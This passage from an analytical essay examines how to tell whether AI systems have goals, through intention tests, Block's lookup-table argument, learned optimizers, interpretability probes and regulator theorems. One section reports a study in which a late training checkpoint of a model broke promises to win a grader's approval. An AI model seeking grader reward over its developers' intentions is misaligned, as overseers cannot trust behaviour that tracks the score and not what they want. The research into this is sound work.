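and no smaller set would do. In one of their examples, a program recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. The user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and will also watch anything addictive. Always recommending addictive videos gives an expected utility of 1, while always recommending comedy gives 0.5. If the user were certain to watch, comedy would also give 1, so the program that recommends addictive videos intends the user to watch. But if the user has fallen asleep with the app running, the program still gets its utility and doesn't intend this, because it couldn't have affected it.

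An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The definition therefore uses the agent's own causal model, which is hard to inspect in an AI system.

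Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition of intention. They represent an adaptive agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes a change to the environment and returns the policy the agent would adopt. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent always chooses the best policy and departs from a default policy only when it gains by doing so.

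Ward and colleagues apply the test to two agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. One agent had trained only on such levels. When the coin was directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its running. The other agent had trained with coins in many places, and it went to the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent had intended to get the coin.

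Researchers often intervene on a language model by changing its prompt. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the person medical help.

In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. But a sentence meant to guarantee an outcome can also change other things. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it made avoiding harm a higher priority than being helpful.

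Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do not put the change in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. They study whether models seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

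To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task. They came from different stages of the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

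| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's choice depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

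### Adaptation as a larger policy

The main objection to all these tests is that they still describe only behaviour. If a system has policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, an observer can combine them into a single function that takes both the environment and the state as inputs. For the corridor robot, this function has ten entries:

| Motors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
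| Normal | up | up | up | stay | down |
| Reversed | down | down | down | stay | up |

An engineer could install this table along with a sensor that detects which way the motors turn. The robot would then adapt to reversed motors just as well as a search program with a corrected model, but it wouldn't predict anything or represent office 3 as a goal.

In an example from the appendix to *Discovering Agents*, a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. In a model of two rounds, the program's second choice depends on its first choice and what that paid. If the analyst removes the first round from the model, an arrow runs directly from the machines' payouts to the program's policy. The program now seems to adapt its policy to the payouts, although it is only responding to something it observed earlier.

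The same agent can be described as following one policy or as switching between several. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions, and proves that every such agent can be described as switching between other policies in infinitely many ways. Even the robot with the five-entry table can be described as switching between "always up", "always stay" and "always down". A robot that learns, like the one that rewrites its table after bad days, can also be described as following a single policy, if that policy takes the robot's whole history as input.

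The CoinRun agents show that this matters in practice. Each is a trained network whose policy takes the screen as input, so one fixed function covers every position of the coin. The second agent still counts as having adapted under Ward and colleagues' test, but Kenton and colleagues would probably not call it an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the buttons started doing something else.

The objection is therefore right that passing the test doesn't show that a system plans or represents its goal. But the larger policy contains facts that the original policy lacks. The robots with the five-entry and ten-entry tables behave identically in the normal corridor, and only a test with reversed motors reveals that one of them can still reach office 3. Tests like this can rule out accidental success like the rock's and show which outcomes an agent pursues only as a means to others. They also support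 predictions about new circumstances, at least ones like those the observer has tested.

An agent's policies reveal more when it can handle more kinds of change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all the decision problems it covers, the causes that affect an agent's utility can be worked out from its best policies under a wide enough range of changes. A wide range also makes it less plausible that the agent is using a table. Five offices and three actions make 15 combinations, each of which can lead to any of the five offices, so there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible corridors. A table covering them all would need about 153 billion entries. The search program would need only a correct model of the corridor it was in to find a way to office 3 whenever there was one.

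## Lookup tables, search and goals represented inside the agent

Suppose an engineer built the table of 153 billion entries, and the robot reached office 3 in every possible corridor where that could be done. Some people would still say that the robot has no goal, because they think a goal is part of the machinery that produces the actions, and a lookup table is the wrong kind of machinery. The best-known argument for a view like this concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it.

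### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges make mistakes, so Block argues against a stronger idea than the test, which is that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. "Intelligence" here means being able to think at all. The word "capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or pretend to be stupid. "Whatever anyone types" includes conversations that never take place, so the definition is about a system's whole policy.

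Block then describes a machine that holds an hour-long conversation using stored strings of sentences. People can type only a finite number of such strings in an hour. A huge team of programmers keeps the ones in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps the reply that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour ends. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the machine is now usually called "Blockhead", which is also the name of Chapman's block-copying program.

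The argument has three premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity by looking up stored conversations.
3. That machine would not be intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

If all three are true, intelligence must be more than the capacity to reply sensibly, and we can't tell from a system's policy whether it is intelligent.

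Block supports the third premise with a story about a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black against one and White against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. The chess is brilliant, but people stop admiring Jones when they learn how he does it. Block takes this to show that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, so he isn't inventing a new meaning for the word.

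Ned Block claims only that one kind of processing, an extremely simple search through an enormous memory, rules out intelligence. He doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, and he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked quite differently.

The argument also extends beyond conversation. Block points out that an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, list every sequence of stimuli and store a response to each, making a robot that acted like a person in every situation. Anyone who thinks such a robot would want nothing can make the same argument about goals by replacing "is intelligent" with "has a goal" in the three premises.

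### How fast a table grows

If an interrogator can choose between n messages at each turn, a table for a conversation of T turns needs about nᵀ entries. Block discusses an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour-long test of 100 sentences. He also describes a smaller version of his machine, which stores a tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If half of the 100 sentences are the interrogator's, the tree needs entries only for those 50.

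*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly from 10,000 common words. This gives about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each of 50 turns. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a much shorter conversation of 100 words, again with a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Table | Calculation | Entries |
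|---|---|---|
| Block's list of strings | (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Block's tree | (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| McDermott's tree | (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ | 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ |
| 100-word conversations | (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

McDermott gives his total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't match his own figures, but the difference hardly matters because either total is far larger than the number of cubic Planck lengths in the observable universe, about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵. A Planck length is far smaller than any known particle.

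Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he estimates each word carries about 5 bits of information. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store that filled the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, could hold enough for 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the machine would gain 0.6 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the store, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out in less than six seconds.

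Block had already answered this kind of objection. The idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also considers amending the definition to exclude systems whose resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism.

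Shieber agrees that the machine is possible in principle. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argues that a long enough test can still provide overwhelming evidence of a general capacity. If a system answers fewer than half of all possible inputs correctly, its chance of answering more than three quarters of k randomly chosen inputs correctly is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Since no table of the required size fits into the universe, a system that passes must also have a more compact way to produce its replies.

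Both seem to be right, because Block is concerned with the definition of intelligence and Shieber with a test for it. Block shows that "intelligent" doesn't mean "replies sensibly". Shieber shows that someone who has talked to a machine for an hour can be confident that it isn't looking up whole conversations. But his result doesn't show what the machine is doing instead, and it applies only to tasks with an enormous number of possible histories, which excludes the corridor, where the table has five rows.

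*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes size part of the definition. If a table has m entries of b bits each, its score is

I = log₂ m / (m b)

With two bits per action, the corridor table scores log₂ 5 / 10 ≈ 0.23. A table for a corridor with a million offices would score about 0.00001, and the one for 100-word conversations would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The score depends on how much the system stores, so two programs with the same policy can have different scores, as Block would expect.

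A lookup table might still be the best that any machine could do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states this possibility precisely as the claim that every program that passes the Turing test needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Today's language models are strong evidence against this claim, because they can hold a conversation for hours and still fit on a few disks.

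### Where the table came from

Another reply to Block is that the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. Block agrees, and compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without being intelligent. The one difference he sees is that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before anyone asked one.

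McDermott thinks this difference is too small to matter. Suppose an actor plays Aunt Bertha live over a text link. Nobody would count this as a machine passing the test. Now suppose a vast crowd of actors prepares a reply to every possible next message, and a machine plays back the one that is needed. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could prepare replies two messages ahead, or even a whole hour ahead, by which time it would have written Block's entire table. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors. He concludes that a table written by people is only a recording of them, and so isn't a fair example of an unintelligent machine that passes the test.

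In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about through a cosmic accident. His objection is that its processing is too simple, which would be true however the table was made. This seems a good answer to the argument about actors, although it is strange to have firm intuitions about a machine that nobody could ever build and that appeared by chance. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, has raised the related question of whether a table that behaves like an agent must have had an agent somewhere in its past.

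### Is the table really unintelligent?

McDermott also rejects the third premise, that the machine isn't intelligent. He assumes that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, apart perhaps from conscious experience. Compilers, the programs that prepare other programs to run, often make code faster by replacing a loop with a longer list of instructions that has the same effect. McDermott proves that if the conversation has a time limit, a series of such changes could turn the model of Aunt Bertha into Block's table, without people having to write the replies. He asks at which step the program would have stopped thinking, if the original could think.

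An engineer could do the same to the corridor robot's search program. The engineer runs the search from each office in turn, starting with office 0, and stores the answer to use in place of the search for that office. After the last office, the engineer can delete the search and the model of the corridor, leaving only the five-entry table, without having changed the robot's actions at any step.

But the robot did change in how it responded to a new target. Before the engineer began, changing the target from 3 to 1 would have redirected the robot wherever it was. Once the answer for office 0 was stored, a new target no longer had any effect there, and by the end it had no effect anywhere. The program had lost its goal, in the sense of a target that guides its actions, even though there was no sharp point at which this happened. Likewise, the lack of a sharp point at which thinking stops doesn't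 show that the table can think. McDermott's argument works only if a mind survives every change that preserves behaviour, which Block denies.

Another of McDermott's arguments is more persuasive. A tree that gives a reply to every possible history is a policy in another form, and every program that converses for a limited time has such a tree. Specifying a position in McDermott's tree takes only about 60,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The hard part is getting from one position to the next, and the tree doesn't specify how a machine does this. The machine might look up the answer or carry out the same calculations as a model of Aunt Bertha. So the tree's existence doesn't show that the machine is simple. Block's argument depends on the machine storing each reply separately, as his own does.

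### Two players of noughts and crosses

The same problem arises with goals in a game small enough for a real table. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The first uses minimax, which looks ahead to the end of the game and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the minimax player, and picks the move with the highest guaranteed score. The second player looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross.

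The two players make the same moves, but Shah finds it natural to say that only the minimax player is trying to win. Shah's reason is that if the rules changed so that three in a row lost, the minimax player would still play perfectly, while the table player would keep completing rows and lose to almost anyone.

This comparison favours the minimax player, which plays well under the new rules only because someone has given it those rules or because it reads the rules before every game. If the old rules were a fixed part of its code, it would complete rows too. If the rules are one of its inputs, the two players never had the same policy. A second table would let the table player adapt too, as with the reversed motors.

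So the example doesn't quite show that two systems with the same policy can differ in whether they have a goal. Shah wants to use goals to predict behaviour in new circumstances, and the minimax algorithm matters for this because it gives an observer a reason to expect success under rules nobody has tried yet.

A comment below the essay suggests that the table player does involve a goal, because somebody needed one to choose the entries. Shah agrees that something must have picked this behaviour from all the alternatives, but adds that it need not be inside the player.

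### Searching with an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective function it represents explicitly. This definition concerns only the system's internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

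The corridor's search program meets this definition, with reaching office 3 as its objective, but the table and comparison programs don't. The definition therefore distinguishes the search program from the other two, and no score computed from the policy can do that.

Shah doubts that search is either necessary or sufficient for having a goal. Searching for actions that start with the letter A, for example, wouldn't be enough to give a program a goal. A reader suggests excluding objectives that depend on how the program happens to label things. The same reader also describes a program that searches for the best policy under some arbitrary objective, but stops as soon as a certain number appears in its memory and then follows whichever policy it was considering. The objective has very little to do with what this program does, so a definition of having a goal would have to require that the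 search controls the actions.

It is harder to decide whether search is necessary. Shah points out that many people pursue goals, although nobody has found a goal stored in the brain that they use to choose their actions. A simpler example appears in the comments on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a short essay that links goal-directedness to having a model of the environment. A program gets out of mazes by always following the wall on its right. This method works in a maze of any size, provided all the walls connect, and it needs no map, prediction or memory of where the program has been.

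The wall-follower does better than the corridor table on several tests of goal-directedness. It succeeds in an unlimited number of mazes, and it still gets out if somebody moves the exit to another part of the outer wall or puts the program back at the start. But nothing in it represents the exit. It succeeds because its simple rule suits a certain kind of maze, much as "always go down" gets the corridor robot to office 0 because the corridor ends there. In a maze with a free-standing block of walls, it can circle the block for ever.

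One contributor to the discussion considers the wall-follower at least somewhat goal-directed. Another replies that the answer depends on whether a programmer wrote the rule or the system learned it, since a system that learned it would probably have had a model of mazes first. That again makes having a goal depend on the rule's history. It seems better to say that the wall-follower is good at getting out of mazes and to leave open whether it wants to. Assuming that it wants to get out predicts its behaviour well in ordinary mazes but badly in mazes where the rule and the supposed goal require different moves.

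### Moving the goal

On another definition, a system has an internal goal if an engineer can make it pursue a different outcome just as competently by changing only one part. A thermostat's dial is an example of such a part.

Suppose the corridor robot's engineer wants it to go to office 1 instead of office 3. The table must change as follows:

| Office | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
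| Goal 3 | up | up | up | stay | down |
| Goal 1 | up | stay | down | down | down |

Three of the five entries are different. In a corridor with a million offices, moving the goal from office 700,000 to office 1 would change 700,000 entries.

In the search program, the engineer has to change only one number, provided the programmer stored the target in one place. The version given earlier contains the number 3 twice, once to check whether the robot has arrived and once to check where a sequence leads. If the engineer changed only the second 3, a robot that started at office 4 would go down to office 3 and stay there, because the arrival check would still use 3.

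The comparison program also passes this test. With 1 in place of 3, it goes up from office 0, stays at office 1 and goes down from the rest. So it has a goal under one structural definition, because an engineer can change the goal, but not under the other, because it doesn't search. Even a table can pass if an engineer writes a separate row of actions for each of the five possible goals, 25 entries in all, and adds a dial that selects the row. The result is a goal-conditioned policy that involves no lookahead.

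| Program | Searches with an objective? | What changes when the goal moves from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-entry table | no | three entries |
| 25-entry table with a dial | no | one number |
| Comparison | no | one number |
| Search | yes | one number |

An engineer can distinguish these programs further by changing the corridor too. Suppose "up" from office 2 now leads to office 0, and "down" from office 0 leads to office 4. With its target at 3, the comparison program sends the robot round offices 0, 1 and 2 forever, and so do both tables. If the engineer corrects the search program's model and leaves its target alone, the robot goes down from office 0 to office 4, then down to office 3. The search program stores its target and its model separately, so an engineer can change either without changing the other.

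Knowing which part of a system holds its goal is useful in practice because it lets us predict what the system will do in a new environment, and it may let us give the system a better goal without retraining it.

### What training puts inside a network

Nobody writes a target into a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out whether it contains one. A network might have memorised good actions instead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites evidence that large networks can memorise huge amounts of random data, so this is a serious possibility. Researchers can test for memorisation with new inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, so a system that gets such cases right must be doing something other than looking up answers. Success on new cases still doesn't show which algorithm the system uses.

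In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program that uses search, would value each possible move in a position. The training data contained about 15 billion of Stockfish's estimates, for positions from 10 million games. To play, the network scored each legal move once and chose the best, without trying out any continuations. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It couldn't have looked up most of its moves, because nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

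The network could fail to finish a game it was winning easily, because many moves looked almost equally good and it could wander between them. The researchers let Stockfish choose in such positions. This weakness makes sense for a network that learned to estimate the chance of winning separately for each position, but someone who thinks of the network as wanting to win would not expect it.

"Without search" means that no search program surrounded the network, though something like a search could still take place inside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also from 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such a search in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, with its usual tree search turned off. They used puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve. They replaced the network's internal activity for a single square with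 its activity from a slightly different position. This disturbed the network's choice of move unusually strongly when the right line of play would reach that square two turns later. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92 per cent of the time in positions with one clearly best line.

The probe shows that the network contains information about the later move, and the replacement experiment shows that the network uses it. Together they are good evidence of look-ahead, at least in positions like these. They don't show that the network compares many possible lines, as minimax does.

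Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to a whole plan in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box stuck. The network had learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning program. For each square, the researchers could use simple probes of the network's internal activity to predict which way the player would next step onto the square and which way it would next push a box off it. The plan was often present before the player moved, and it improved if the player had to stand still for a few steps first.

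They then wrote a different plan into the network by adding the patterns that the probes had learned to recognise. This could make the player take a longer route than it would have chosen, so the patterns helped to cause its behaviour.

None of these experiments located a goal in the engineer's sense. Bush and colleagues changed the route by which the player solved the puzzle, but they didn't adjust a setting that changed where it tried to put the boxes. A network could have parts that predict and plan together while its objective is spread through everything it has learned. The results do show that a system can look ahead without a visible search program, contrary to what the corridor table might suggest.

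### Probes for goals

Some researchers have tried to detect goals from a network's internals directly. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin with a definition based on behaviour. They compare two ways of generating a policy: choosing one at random from all possible policies, and choosing a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

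G(π) = P(π | from a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

In a simplified version for the corridor, the random reward goes to one of the five offices, for arriving or staying there. The robot's table is the only optimal policy when the reward is at office 3, so this method produces it with probability 1/5. Choosing at random from the 243 policies produces it with probability 1/243. G is therefore 243/5 = 48.6. All three corridor programs get this score, and Xu and Rivera describe their definition as agnostic about an agent's internal structure.

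For larger problems, they trained a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. They tried this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies derived from a reward did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

Xu and Rivera then studied the internal activity of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every token of a solution, others on ten random tokens and others on only one. They meant the sparse feedback to resemble a sparse reward, which an agent can collect only by looking far ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the versions by their activity. When they tested it on versions trained on a different set of problems, it still put the three kinds in the right order.

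The classifier clearly detected something about the training, but it may not have been goal-directedness. A model that gets feedback on only one token per solution gets much less feedback in total, so it may have changed less. All the versions were also learning to predict text, so it isn't obvious that any of them was looking further ahead than the others. Testing whether the one-token versions behaved more far-sightedly would help settle this.

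Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because the same goal can be realised in so many ways, a property philosophers call multiple realisability.

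A probe of a network's weights could fail because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has two layers, each multiplying its input by one weight, and has learned to multiply by 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, −2 and −3, or 60 and 0.1. A probe that treats each weight separately finds no pattern in these networks, but one that multiplied the two weights together would get 6 every time.

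The experiment shows that these probes couldn't tell the two tasks apart from raw weights with up to 1,000 examples. It doesn't show that the information was missing, because a network's weights determine everything it does. Anyone could identify a network's task by running it on some points from each task, unless the same boundary happened to separate the clusters in both. We also learn little from the experiment about goals in any richer sense, since sorting points into clusters involves no future to look ahead to. Probing was easier for chess and Sokoban, because those probes read activity inside a single network while it was playing.

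Multiple realisability is still an obstacle to building a general goal detector. A probe trained on comparison programs that use a 3 would miss the version written without one. One advantage of defining a goal by what happens when somebody changes it is that an investigator doesn't need to know how a system stores its goal. They can alter its parts one at a time and see whether the robot ends up somewhere else, although a large network has far too many combinations of parts to try them all.

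An animal may also reach its goals without representing them as goals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which neurons in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. This measure resembles Horswill's progress function for the corridor, except that the mouse's brain computes it.

Part of a goal may lie outside the agent. In another of their examples, a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An investigator who could read the mouse's brain perfectly would find "yellow" and nothing about cheese. The investigator could then predict that the mouse will run to a yellow sponge and ignore a white cheese, but couldn't tell from the brain alone whether the mouse's goal is cheese in a cage where only the cheese is yellow.

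## What competent behaviour requires inside the agent

An investigator who knows a machine's whole policy can infer some of its internal features without opening it, because a machine without those features couldn't follow that policy. The most exact result of this kind is about memory.

### The smallest machine for a policy

Take the corridor robot that senses only the two ends and uses one bit of memory to stop at office 3. Its action depends on the present reading and on whether it has read "upper end" before:

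| Earlier "upper end" reading? | Lower end | In between | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | up | up | down |
| yes | up | stay | down |

Two histories are equivalent if the policy gives the same actions after both, whatever readings come next. This divides histories into two classes, those with an "upper end" reading and those without one. Histories within a class are equivalent, but the classes differ because, if the next reading is "in between", the policy gives "stay" after a history with an "upper end" reading and "up" after a history without one.

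Any deterministic machine for this policy needs at least two internal states. If a machine were in the same state after histories from both classes, it would respond to "in between" in the same way, and one of the responses would be wrong. The same argument shows that a machine for any policy needs at least one state per class, so no finite machine can implement a policy with infinitely many classes. One state per class is also enough, because after each reading the machine can move to the state for the longer history's class. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem behind this in the late 1950s, for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

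The smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. A robot that counted every visit to the upper end would have many more states, but an engineer could group them into "none so far" and "at least one" and recover the two-state machine. Grouping the states of any deterministic machine for the policy in this way gives the smallest one.

This is a fact about the inside of the robot, but we can infer little about goals from it. The classes determine what a machine must remember from one reading to the next, but not how it uses that memory and a new reading to select an action. When the robot can sense which office it is in, all its histories are equivalent and it needs no memory. The table, comparison and search programs all work without memory in that case, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them.

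The classes also depend only on the policy, not on whether the policy is good. A robot that twitched after every second reading would need two states as well. A theorem that connects an agent's internal states with the world needs an assumption about how well the agent performs.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made an early attempt. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

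H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose the corridor robot starts at a random office. The regulator sees which office it is and chooses a route of four moves. The outcome is the office where the robot ends up. If the robot always ends up at office 3, the entropy of the outcome is 0. If it ends up at office 3 half the time and at office 4 half the time, the entropy is 1 bit.

According to the theorem, among regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest chooses its action as a function of the system's state, without randomness. Suppose that from office 1 the regulator sometimes chooses a route to office 3 and sometimes one to office 4. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall. So in an optimal regulator, all the routes it uses from office 1 must lead to the same place. Choosing among them at random gains nothing, so the simplest regulator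 always takes the same one.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states. They conclude that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must build models of its environment. They allow for optimal regulators that are not models, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

The weakness is that the mapping can be constant. The route "down, down, down, down" takes the robot to office 0 from every start, so a regulator that always chooses it has an outcome entropy of 0. It counts as a model of the corridor even though its action carries no information about where the robot started. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so this regulator does as well as one that always sends the robot to office 3, even if someone is waiting there.

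John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one. Both criticisms seem right. The proof is sound, but it establishes only that a good regulator needn't be random.

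Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators that observe only part of the system and to outcomes that involve chance. The regulator receives an observation X that carries some information about S. A good regulator still has no unnecessary randomness, and it takes the same action for any two observations that imply the same probabilities for S. For example, if a yellow light and an amber light both mean a 30 per cent chance of rain, it responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves like a regulator that calculates the chance of rain and then discards the colour of the light.

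Wentworth had already proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility, where the best action after each observation can be found separately. Entropy makes the problem harder because it depends on the outcomes after all observations together. If a robot always ends up at office 3 in the morning and office 4 in the afternoon, its final location has zero entropy at either time of day, but 1 bit over the whole day.

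Harwood acknowledges that a constant policy still satisfies the generalised theorem, and stresses that all these versions of the theorem are about behaviour. A regulator can treat the yellow and amber lights alike because it calculated the chance of rain, or because somebody wired both to the same switch.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. This result is closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to a claim about the agent's internal mechanism.

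### Reading the world off a policy

A stronger theorem needs a more demanding test than keeping one outcome steady. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue many goals, and model such an agent as a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a history and a goal and returns an action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, that the chances of each result of an action in a given state never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and must not choose at random.

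A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, now, at the next time step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Some goals include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

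Either-or goals make it possible to read probabilities off the policy. Suppose the floor outside office 2 is slippery, so "up" takes the robot from office 2 to office 3 with probability P and otherwise leaves it where it is. The robot starts at office 0 and has to try this move ten times, returning to office 2 whenever necessary. It can succeed in two ways:

- begin with "up", and reach office 3 in at most r of the ten tries
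- begin with "down", and reach it in more than r

The robot's first action is in effect a bet on how often the move will work. If P is 0.7, the chances are:

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | up |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | up |

An observer who doesn't know P can look up the policy's first action for each r without running the robot. The change from "down" to "up" at r = 7 shows that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries would narrow the range. By asking about other moves in the same way, the observer can estimate how every action works in every state.

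The answer is less precise when the robot is less competent. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet when that bet's chance of winning is at least half the better bet's. This is true when r is 6 or 7, so the change could come anywhere from 6 to 8.

Richens and colleagues prove that for goals of depth up to n, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

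Each try takes two steps of depth, one for the move and one for its result, and the opening bet adds one step, so a hundred tries need a depth of 201. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.053. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as is achievable, but the same bound would hold if it met that standard for goals of depth 1,801.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, n is 201 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.0105, which is larger than P itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard even if we can't tell from its policy whether a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen.

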